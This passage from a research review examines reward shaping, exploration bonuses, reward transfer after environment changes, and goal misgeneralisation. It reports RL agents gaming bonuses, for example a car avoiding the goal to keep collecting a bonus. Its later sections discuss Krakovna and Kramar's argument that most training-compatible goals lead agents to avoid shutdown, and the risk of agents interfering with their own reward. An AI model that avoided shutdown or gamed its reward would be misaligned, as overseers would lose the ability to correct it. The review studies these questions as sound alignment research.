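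An entropy bonus, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, kept agents switching between the correct lever and others. Unlike the bonus for the count of levers tried, this one never runs out. Pulling a wrong lever once every ten steps loses a reward of 10 but keeps the bonus at about 3.3 per step (with natural logarithms), or about 33 over ten steps.

Lidayan and colleagues then turned to Mountain Car, where each step costs the underpowered car 1 and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. They trained ten agents with PPO for each of these bonuses:

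| Added reward | Early exploration | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | Further uphill | Avoids the goal |
| Change in a potential equal to the current distance | No clear benefit | Optimum preserved, but no faster learning |
| Change in a potential equal to the greatest distance so far | Further uphill, sooner | Reaches the goal sooner |

The direct bonus taught the car to avoid the goal because reaching it ended the episode and stopped the bonus. Lidayan and colleagues multiplied the distance by 4, so the bonus exceeded the penalty of −1 whenever the car was more than 0.25 units from the bottom. With a small enough multiplier, reaching the goal would have been best.

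The classic potential is safe at any scale, but it takes reward away when the car rolls back down, which the car has to do to build up speed. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this may be why it did not help. The greatest distance the car has reached so far does not fall when the car rolls back. They carried this record over from one episode to the next and smoothed it because the car sometimes reached a new height by luck before it could do so consistently.

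They also had to correct for varying episode lengths. When the potential is constant and positive, each additional step adds a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)Φ, so the agent would gain by ending the episode early for any reason. They therefore added, at the final step, the shaping rewards the agent would have received over the rest of the 200 steps.

A similar potential can repair the surprise bonus. Lidayan and colleagues split the bonus into two parts. The first is a classic potential, based on a fixed model's error in each state, that encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The second is a potential based on the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, and it encourages the agent to learn how the world works. Watching television cannot improve that accuracy indefinitely. In 20 training runs in the row of eight states, agents with the repaired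 bonus found the task reward sooner than unshaped agents and did not get stuck watching television.

### Cancelling bonuses at the end of an episode

Designing such potentials takes work for each new bonus. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to convert existing bonuses into potential-based form automatically. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts all the bonuses already given, scaled up to make the discounted total zero. This provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. Most novelty and surprise bonuses meet this condition.

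They tested the conversion in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. The novelty bonus was α/n on the nth visit to a state within an episode. Such a bonus can make it worthwhile to delay. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step reduces the value of the goal by at most 0.005, so by their calculation the agent gains by waiting on any square it has visited fewer than four times. These were the results for those settings, with episodes of at most 640 steps:

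| Added reward | Training steps needed | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | 634.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Converted bonus | Never learned | 634.7 |
| Converted bonus, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The conversion worked here only when the program also subtracted the average bonus from each step. Forbes and colleagues explain that without this correction, every step except the last tends to earn a positive bonus, while the last brings a large penalty. The agent can then learn that places near the end of an episode, including the goal, are bad. When the bonus was much weaker and γ = 0.99, agents with the plain novelty bonus learned fastest, but agents with no bonus ended with the shortest episodes.

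An agent that foresaw the final subtraction would have no incentive to pursue the bonus. Forbes and colleagues therefore consider it an advantage that the subtraction comes late and is hard to learn about. The method relies on the agent pursuing the bonus for a while and then stopping, so if training ends too early, the agent may still be pursuing it.

Lidayan and colleagues object that the cancellation is wrong for potentials that measure the value of information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. They did set the potential to zero at the end of each bandit game, but each player plays only one game, so its knowledge of the arms is useless afterwards. Their objection is a reasonable criticism of how the bonus measures the worth of the agent's knowledge, but it does not undermine the guarantee of Forbes and colleagues. That guarantee is exact for every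 episode, whereas the guarantee for never-decreasing potentials is approximate and may take effect late.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, does not address the objection but reports a more practical problem. The researchers applied the conversion to *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from the first step at the end of such an episode requires a penalty about 10^19 times as large as the bonus. The agents almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point. These were single runs, but the researchers observed penalties of that size directly.

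Cancelling each bonus after a fixed delay avoids the enormous penalties. The best delay tested was a single step, but agents still scored lower with it than with the plain bonus. In another test, the bonus shrank gradually to zero by the middle of training. Scores fell as the bonus shrank and did not recover.

The replacement adjusts the bonus only when it would change whether an action looks better or worse than the policy's average under the task reward, and only enough to prevent that change. The corrected bonus need not be potential-based. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem because the correction is fitted to the particular task.

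The proof assumes exact values, but a critic's estimates are poor early in training. The best-scoring version therefore phases in the correction, and it outperformed the plain bonus over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). Its agents start training with the uncorrected exploration bonus, so they can learn habits that later training has to undo.

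## A moved wall and a disabled robot: optimising a shaped reward after the environment changes

The agents described so far acted on policies or values stored during training. Suppose instead that an agent adopted the shaped reward R + F as its objective and recalculated the best actions whenever its environment changed. The 1999 theorem holds under any dynamics, so it would apply to this agent directly. The agent would make the same choices as one that had adopted R alone, provided it calculated F from the states it actually passed through, discounted by the same γ as in training and looked far enough ahead.

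But each of these conditions can fail. The agent may store the shaping reward in a form that depends on the old environment, or it may plan with a shorter horizon or a different discount factor than the designer assumed.

### A corridor with swapped buttons

The robot from the earlier example starts two steps from its target, with γ = 0.9, a task reward of 1 on arrival and a potential equal to minus its distance from the target. Its red button moves it one step towards the target. Its blue button moves it one step back, or leaves it in place if it is already two steps away.

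Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shaping reward stored as a function of the state and the action is no longer potential-based if the dynamics change. The stored number is γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T(s, a) is the state the action led to under the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics, the action leads to a different state, but the stored number stays the same.

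Now let the two buttons swap effects. The shaping rewards are then:

| Position and button | Stored before the swap | Recomputed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps away, red | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Two steps away, blue | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| One step away, red | 1 | −0.8 |
| One step away, blue | −0.8 | 1 |

With the stored numbers, a robot that presses red forever stays two steps from the target and collects 1.1 at each step, for a return of 11. Pressing blue twice takes it to the target, but the return, including the task reward, is only 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8 + 1) = 0.38. The best policy under this reward is to keep pressing red.

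A robot that stores Φ and recomputes the difference in potential from the actual next state avoids this problem. Pressing red forever now returns 2, and pressing blue twice returns 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9. The gap of 0.9 comes entirely from the task reward. The theorem holds even if the old potential is a poor guide in the new environment, for example because it measures distance around a wall that has since moved.

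A stored shaping reward does not always change the outcome. With the smaller potential Φ = V\*, which is 0.9 two steps away and 1 one step away, pressing blue twice still returns 0.64 and pressing red forever returns 0. The potential would have to be about 3.5 times as large for the robot to stay where it was.

This robot recovers because it still receives the task reward only on arrival. Suppose it had instead stored the whole shaped reward, including the task reward, for each state and action. With Φ = V\*, the stored numbers are the optimal advantages from the old environment: 0 for red in both positions, and −0.09 and −0.19 for blue. No sequence of actions can return more than 0, and pressing red always returns exactly 0, so the old actions remain optimal under this reward whatever the buttons now do. The robot would be optimising its stored reward perfectly, though an observer might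 call its behaviour a habit.

### A shorter horizon or a different discount

A robot that recomputes F correctly can still choose the wrong plan if it sums rewards over only the next H steps. The telescoping sum then leaves γ^H Φ(s_H), which favours plans that end in a state with a high potential. The same problem occurs when an episode ends with a non-zero potential.

Suppose the robot stands on a platform with a potential of 2, three steps from a target with a potential of 0. Walking to the target contributes a discounted task reward of 0.81. If the robot plans three steps ahead, staying on the platform contributes a discounted potential of 0.729 × 2 = 1.46, so it stays. It faces the same comparison when it plans again at the next step, so it stays again. It sets off only if it plans at least nine steps ahead, because over nine steps the discounted potential shrinks to 0.77, which is less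 than the task reward.

The leftover can also help. If Φ equals V\* in the current environment, a robot that looks one step ahead maximises R + γV\*(s′) and so chooses the best action. Without shaping, a robot that plans two steps ahead would not detect a reward three steps away. The quality of the potential therefore affects which behaviour is best when the horizon is short, but not when it is unlimited.

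A mismatched discount factor has the same effect here as in the humanoid experiment. If F uses γ but the agent discounts by δ, the agent in effect receives an extra (γ − δ)Φ(s) in each later state. With δ = 0.9, γ = 0.99 and Φ = 10, that is 0.9 per step, or a discounted total of 9 if the agent stays there forever.

The individual shaping rewards do not show this. Staying in the state earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 at each step, a small penalty, while leaving for a target with a potential of 0 earns −10 at once. For an agent that discounts by 0.99, the small penalties also add up to −10, so any positive task reward is enough to make it leave. For an agent that discounts by 0.9, they add up to only −1, so it leaves only for a task reward above 9. If δ were larger than γ, the agent would instead have a reason to avoid states with a positive potential.

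### The maze and the four-legged robot

Fu and colleagues studied stored rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. They trained policies on a true reward to serve as the experts, and hid that reward from the program. Potential-based shaping would not change the expert's behaviour, so the program may recover a shaped reward even if nobody meant to add shaping.

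Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains two networks against each other, a discriminator and a new policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's. The policy trains on a reward calculated from the discriminator's output, which pushes it towards behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's. If the learned reward can be any function of state and action, it ends up as the expert's advantage. As in the corridor example, an agent that optimises this reward repeats the old actions.

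To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split the learned function into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, is restricted to depend only on the state, while h can absorb any shaping. They prove that g recovers the true reward and h recovers V\*, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and meets a further condition. One can then discard h and train a new agent on g in a changed environment.

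The first test used randomly generated tasks with 16 states and four actions, where any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped reward.

Their next test used a small maze in which a point has to move round a wall to a target. The opening was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. In another test, the demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, that ran forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. They trained a new policy on each learned reward in the changed environment and, for comparison, also transferred a policy that had learned to imitate the expert. These are the average scores over five runs, measured by the true reward:

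| What the researchers transferred | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Learned reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The new policy trained on the state-action reward headed towards the old route, which the wall now blocked, and scored about the same as the copied policy. The disabled ant could no longer use its old sideways gait. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn forwards and crawl on its two hind legs. With the state-action reward or the copied policy, it did not move forwards at all.

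Even with the action removed from the reward, the ant scored 130.3, far below the 315.5 that the true reward made possible. Removing the action also lowered the score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, where the environment did not change. The state-only version scored 891.9 and the state-action version scored 1,839.8. A state-only reward cannot represent a penalty on actions themselves, such as one for using too much force.

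A program inferred these rewards from demonstrations rather than finding them inside an agent, and the researchers then trained new policies on them from scratch. The experiments are good evidence of what an agent would do if it had stored a reward as a function of state and action and optimised it in a new environment, but they do not test whether trained agents store rewards at all.

Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that their proof doesn't fully support: a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Their counterexample, in which two actions swap effects much like the red and blue buttons, rules out rewards that depend only on the state and action. But by the 1999 theorem, a true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), calculated from the actual next state, works under all dynamics even though it depends on two states.

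### Which changes are harmless for which uses

Whether a difference between two rewards matters depends on what one wants to do with them. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave various quantities the same in a fixed environment. These are some of their results, setting aside changes to the rewards of steps that can never occur:

| Use of the reward | Harmless changes |
|---|---|
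| Finding the optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same set of best actions in every state |
| Predicting a Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average |
| Calculating Q-values | Only moving reward between next states in this way |
| Ranking gambles over complete runs | Multiplying by a positive number, and shaping with the same potential in all starting states |

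The same table applies to inferring a reward. If someone observes only a Boltzmann-rational policy, for example, the changes in the second row are exactly the ones they cannot detect. A source of data is good enough for a use if none of the changes it leaves undetected affect that use. A Boltzmann-rational policy is therefore enough to find the optimal policies in the same environment, but not to calculate Q-values, because the potential remains unknown.

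Two rewards can also give identical Q-values in one environment but different ones in another. Suppose pressing red takes the robot to the target half the time and otherwise leaves it in place. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 11 for reaching the target and −9 for staying, so the two give identical Q-values. If pressing red now always takes the robot to the target, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 11. Other pairs of values that average 1 could give any number for reaching the target, including a large penalty.

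Skalse and colleagues prove that this is possible for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, all at once. Even someone who knew an agent's Q-values in training perfectly could therefore infer almost nothing about the reward it would pursue under sufficiently different dynamics. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. It also counts every reward that fits the data as possible, whereas a learning program may strongly favour simple ones.

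### When a learned reward transfers

Restricting the reward to states prevents redistributing it between outcomes, but it does not always remove shaping. Fu and colleagues' proof also requires that all the environment's states be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as too restrictive and hard to check. They propose a condition on the matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy:

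rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that a function must be constant if its average over the next states always equals its current value. Zhang and colleagues state that the condition is necessary and sufficient for a state-only reward to transfer when γ is close to 1. They also show that large random transition matrices meet this condition with high probability, even with a few known obstacles.

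A small example suggests that the rank condition is too weak. Suppose a robot in a hall must enter one of two rooms at each visit and then return to the hall. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 0 in the hall and 1 in both rooms adds 0.9 to the reward in the hall and subtracts 1 in each room. This potential-based shaping doesn't change the robot's choice of room. The rank condition holds, and the added reward depends only on the state. But if one of the doors jams and the robot can now wait in the hall, it will wait there forever. Under the shaped reward, waiting earns 9, while repeatedly visiting the other room, whose true reward is 1, earns only about 4.7.

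The same failure occurs with γ close to 1. The proof solves its equations as if the added reward were zero, so it misses potentials like this one. Fu and colleagues' stricter condition correctly excludes the example, because no state can lead to both the hall and a room.

The experiments in the 2024 paper are more persuasive than its theorem. Zhang and colleagues repeated the maze and ant tests, adding mazes with more walls and an ant with legs twice as long. They inferred the reward with PPO and then trained the new policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Over five seeds, the resulting policies scored close to those trained on the true reward in all the tests. Rewards inferred with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. The training algorithm may therefore partly explain the disabled ant's low score in 2017.

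Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the expert in more than one environment. In the corridor, a demonstration before the swap fits both "reach the target" and "press red". Seeing the expert press blue after the swap rules out "press red". *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, without restrictions on the reward, observing a single expert does not guarantee exact transfer even to all nearby dynamics. With two experts, the transfer error shrinks as their environments become more different by a geometric measure.

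Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose where to ask for demonstrations. It first cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment whose optimal policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across these environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In their experiments, the program needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption when the goal is unknown.

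### If all compatible rewards were equally likely

Most of these methods try to narrow down the possible reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead ask what a typical reward function from the whole set would lead an agent to do. They assume that a trained agent learns some reward function as its goal, which may differ from the one its designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function that makes the agent's actions optimal in the states it visited during training.

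Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are compatible with that training. In a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, agents ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to select any goal in the set. They then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or continue to other states, none of which it visited in training. Suppose it can revisit n of these states repeatedly. If a goal favours shutting down, it must give the shutdown state a higher reward than any of the n states, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of the n states gives a goal that favours continuing. The swap doesn't affect the training states,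 so the new goal is also compatible.

Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least n counterparts that favour continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. The proof also requires non-negative rewards and a discount factor close enough to 1.

Under the equal-likelihood assumption, shaping could change what an agent was likely to value only by changing which states it visited in training or how well it learned the task. If a shaped and an unshaped agent visited the same states and ended up taking the same actions there, they would have the same compatible goals, and each goal would be as likely for one agent as for the other. This result follows because the assumption ignores everything else about how the agent learned, including the features its network came to rely on.

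In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that the assumption is implausible. He gives the example of a person who finds an unattended albino snake, which is a new situation for them, and can steal it or walk away. If every compatible goal were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall further with every additional option, such as using the snake to scare children. But someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal this one. Thorstad holds that trained networks likewise learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

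Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely it is to hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related criticism that their argument replaces one idealisation, an optimal agent, with another, an agent that acquires a goal compatible with its training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals can give only limited support to the claim that most goals favour seeking power.

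Thorstad convincingly objects to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely, but his objection does not show that agents carry the intended goal into new situations. The CoinRun agents also generalised from what they had learned, and they ran past the coin. Shaping may matter if learned features determine which compatible goal an agent adopts. For example, a potential based on camera brightness could lead the robot to steer by the lamp, as conjectured earlier.

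## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another: do earlier rewards leave lasting preferences?

Researchers disagree about how reward gives an agent its goals, which affects what they should expect from shaping. Some think an agent that trains for long enough pursues whatever its reward function ranks highest. If so, two reward functions that rank policies the same way, such as R and R + F under potential-based shaping, should produce agents with the same goals. Others think each reward changes the agent a little, and its goals accumulate from those changes. Two reward functions with the same optimum could then produce different goals, because they reward different things along the way.

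### Reward as a goal or as a series of updates

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defends the second view, although he held the first during his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete the task without reward. He does not expect training to produce such agents by default. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the tendencies that led the robot to do so, such as grabbing any rubbish in the centre of its view. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no reason to press the button itself, because no earlier reward strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

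In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, only because this helps it learn to stand. In his 2022 essay, Turner calls reward shaping the most prominent counterexample to the idea that a reward function expresses what its designer ultimately prefers.

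One argument for the first view comes from convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find an optimal policy. Turner describes one of these algorithms, value iteration, which stores a value for every state and repeatedly updates it from the values of neighbouring states. A very large reward anywhere eventually raises the values of states far away, so if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the resulting policy would be to travel there and take it. People don't end up doing this because they do not try everything, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents. This is reasonable for a robot but too strong for a small simulated task like the corridor, where a Q-learner can try every action many times.

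Another argument for the first view is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at its goal and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022, and the essay now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The difference matters for shaping because, when a program compares rewards with a critic's predictions, a positive reward that falls short of the prediction makes the action that earned it less likely. The effect of a shaping reward therefore depends on the action's advantage, which potential-based shaping leaves unchanged.

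For this reason, Turner's argument applies more easily to other bonuses. In the corridor, the bonus of 1 for each step right keeps the direct walk optimal but changes the updates, so it could leave the agent tending to step right even when the goal is on its left. If Turner's argument is right, potential-based shaping should change an agent's goals only through noise, errors in the critic or different experiences.

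### Replies to Turner

In a reply to Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything. But he argues that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing actions for their reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. He thinks limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition.

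Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, responds that early experience may determine what the agent wants before later experience can. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want either one or both. An agent that mainly wants to complete the task, and already understands its situation, can then avoid exploring places where the two diverge. Richard Ngo adds that training may end before an agent explores those places, even if it never decided to avoid them.

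In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden suggests that the answer depends on where the reward fails to match the task. If they match almost perfectly except in a few extreme situations, such as when the agent seizes control of its reward, the agent may never learn to seek reward. If small mismatches occur everywhere, an agent that reasons about reward always earns slightly more, so training keeps pushing the agent towards such reasoning. Byrnes answers that other influences, such as regularisation, which penalises some policies during training, can outweigh a small difference in reward.

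Finnveden's distinction helps compare kinds of shaping. A direct bonus for good posture creates a small mismatch at every step, so an agent can keep earning more by pursuing the bonus instead of the task. Potential-based shaping adds the same total for every policy, so pursuing the shaping reward instead of the task cannot earn the agent more.

In September 2023, Turner clarified that his essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which train a policy directly, without a model that the agent can use to plan. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, which assesses the theory that grew out of such arguments, agrees that the whole training process, including the agent's starting point and the order of its tasks, determines how the agent behaves. But it points to MuZero, which learns a model and uses it to search for actions with high predicted value. It also warns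 that large exploration bonuses may lead an agent to try unusual things, including interfering with its own reward.

The first view fits planning agents better. If an agent searches far enough ahead with an accurate model, it finds the actual rewards at the end of each plan, and errors in its learned estimates matter less. For example, a Go program rewarded only for winning may give up territory when it is ahead because this makes the win safer, even if holding territory usually helps it win. If a planning agent had a shaped reward, its choices would depend on whether it calculated F correctly and looked far enough ahead, as in the corridor with swapped buttons. Turner's argument matters most for agents that act on a trained policy without such a search.

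### Choosing between objects in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents trained on one goal and then another keep preferences from the earlier stage. The agents moved through randomly generated 8×8 mazes, which they saw as images. Each maze contained a black, red or blue goal object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step that didn't reach it gave −0.1. Episodes also ended after 200 steps, with no further reward.

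The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy with a different red or black goal. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total. For a later part of the study, they trained 190 more agents with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298.

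Each test maze contained two objects, and the study recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. The objects included a new colour and two new shapes, and made 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair 100 times, bringing the study to more than 8 million test episodes. The 108 agents in the main analysis had never encountered two objects in one maze during training, so their reward had never favoured one object over another in a direct choice.

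Brown and Young first checked whether the agents chose consistently. They scored each object for each agent and assumed that the odds of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. If an agent chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, it should then choose A over C at 6 to 1. They calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of these pairs.

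The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences between objects, although training had not required any. These preferences depended on which features the network learned most easily. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the weakest influence, probably because the maze walls were also black.

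Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. To check that this pattern was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed in only one feature of the first goal. Agents trained on a feature only in the first stage ended up valuing it much more than agents never trained on it.

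When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and slowed learning about the new one. For example, an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross ended with a strong preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Swapping the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. When the goals had no feature in common, order had little effect.

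### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these results with a method they call latent policy gradients. It treats an object's value v as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. If the object is alone in a maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v/(1 + e^v). The model then simulates training as gradient ascent on:

J = p + τh(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when the agent reaches the object half the time. It keeps the simulated agent from reaching the object every time, and τ sets the strength of this effect. The slope of J with respect to v is (1 − τv)p(1 − p), so training stops when v reaches 1/τ.

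Suppose τ is 0.5, all features are equally easy to learn and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then raises the values of red and cross equally until they add up to 2. A second stage starts from the values left by the first and changes only the features of the new goal. If training continues until it stops by itself, the final values are:

| Training goals in order | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
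|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

This simple version reproduces the main findings. In the second row, the values of blue and diamond persist because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the fourth row, the agent already values red when it meets the red cross, so the red cross starts with a value of 1 and needs only 1 more. Red and cross each get half of that. The result resembles blocking in psychology, where an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

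The full model lets features differ in how easily the agent learns them and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 fitted numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with a version that ignores the order of the stages and a version that uses only the last stage. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

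| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which supports the finding that early preferences persist. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference overall. Order matters mainly when the goals share a feature, and it explains only a small part of the variation between agents.

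Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed and used one algorithm and one kind of network in one kind of maze. The many combinations of goals partly make up for the single seeds, since each feature appears in many agents. The results may also not hold after training much longer than the two stages of 3 million steps, and they mention research suggesting that longer training could weaken the effects of earlier values.

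### Removing a bonus partway through training

Designers often use a shaping bonus early in training and later remove it. The maze results suggest that an agent can keep pursuing what the bonus rewarded, especially if doing so doesn't reduce its reward in later training. For example, a robot that earned a bonus for approaching lamps might still go to a lamp in a new room, even after long training on the task reward alone.

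In the model, such a preference would fade if acting on it interfered with a later goal. Suppose an agent trains on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, with a blue diamond present as a distractor in the second stage. Pursuing the diamond competes with reaching the cross, so gradient ascent lowers the diamond's value. With the same simplified numbers as before, the value falls from 2 to about 0.07, whereas it stays at 2 without the distractor. After removing a bonus, it may therefore help to include later situations in which pursuing its old target interferes with the task.

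Blocking could cause a different problem. If the robot learns from an early bonus to steer by lamps, and the target usually stands under one, it may succeed so often that it learns little about the target itself from the task reward. Removing the bonus would not correct this, because steering by lamps would still earn the task reward.

These are extrapolations from a different kind of reward. Brown and Young's agents first trained on a complete goal by itself, whereas a shaping bonus is added to a task reward that is present from the start. An agent that receives both can learn about the task before the bonus disappears, so the bonus may leave a weaker preference than a separate first goal would.

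The first-stage reward was also not potential-based. Reaching a blue diamond gave a reward of 1 that nothing later took away, so the optimal policy differed from the one in the second stage. The model simulates exact gradient ascent, so it predicts that adding potential-based shaping to either stage would not change the final preferences. Any effect in real agents would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as the critic or exploration. In the maze agents, the policy and the critic shared image-processing layers, so the critic's errors could have influenced which features the policy used.

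### When a proxy and the goal agree in training

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even if the reward never changes, when pursuing a proxy goal earns nearly as much reward in training as pursuing the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a good proxy for going to the cheese.

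They call a maze distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores badly on the true goal. Suppose only one training maze in 1,000 is distinguishing and returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 in average return. If training stops within 0.001 of the optimum, it may well produce this mouse. But if 90% of the mazes the mouse later meets are distinguishing and it loses 0.5 in each, its average return will be 0.45 below the best possible. Their first theorem generalizes this argument.

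The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how often it will, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the learner's tendency to find some policies more easily than others. Brown and Young's results are evidence about that tendency. They show that salient features and earlier goals influence what an agent pursues when its reward fits more than one goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on minimax expected regret instead of average return. Regret is the best possible return in a maze minus the return of the agent's policy. An adversary looks for mazes where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner.

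Their second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, provided the adversary could have chosen any of the new mazes. The proof is short if the agent can see the whole layout. Some policy is then optimal in every maze, so the best worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each maze.

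In their experiments, agents trained on randomly sampled mazes often pursued the proxy. Regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too, and more advanced versions failed less often. The approach requires designers to generate mazes that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and to reward the agent correctly in them. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) instead studies agents that ask an expert for help when they meet a new situation, and tests the idea in CoinRun.

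Potential-based shaping is compatible with training on regret because it leaves every policy's regret in a given maze unchanged. An adversary that calculated regret exactly would choose the same mazes with and without shaping. Shaping therefore cannot make a proxy better or worse by either objective, but it could still influence which of several nearly optimal policies training finds.

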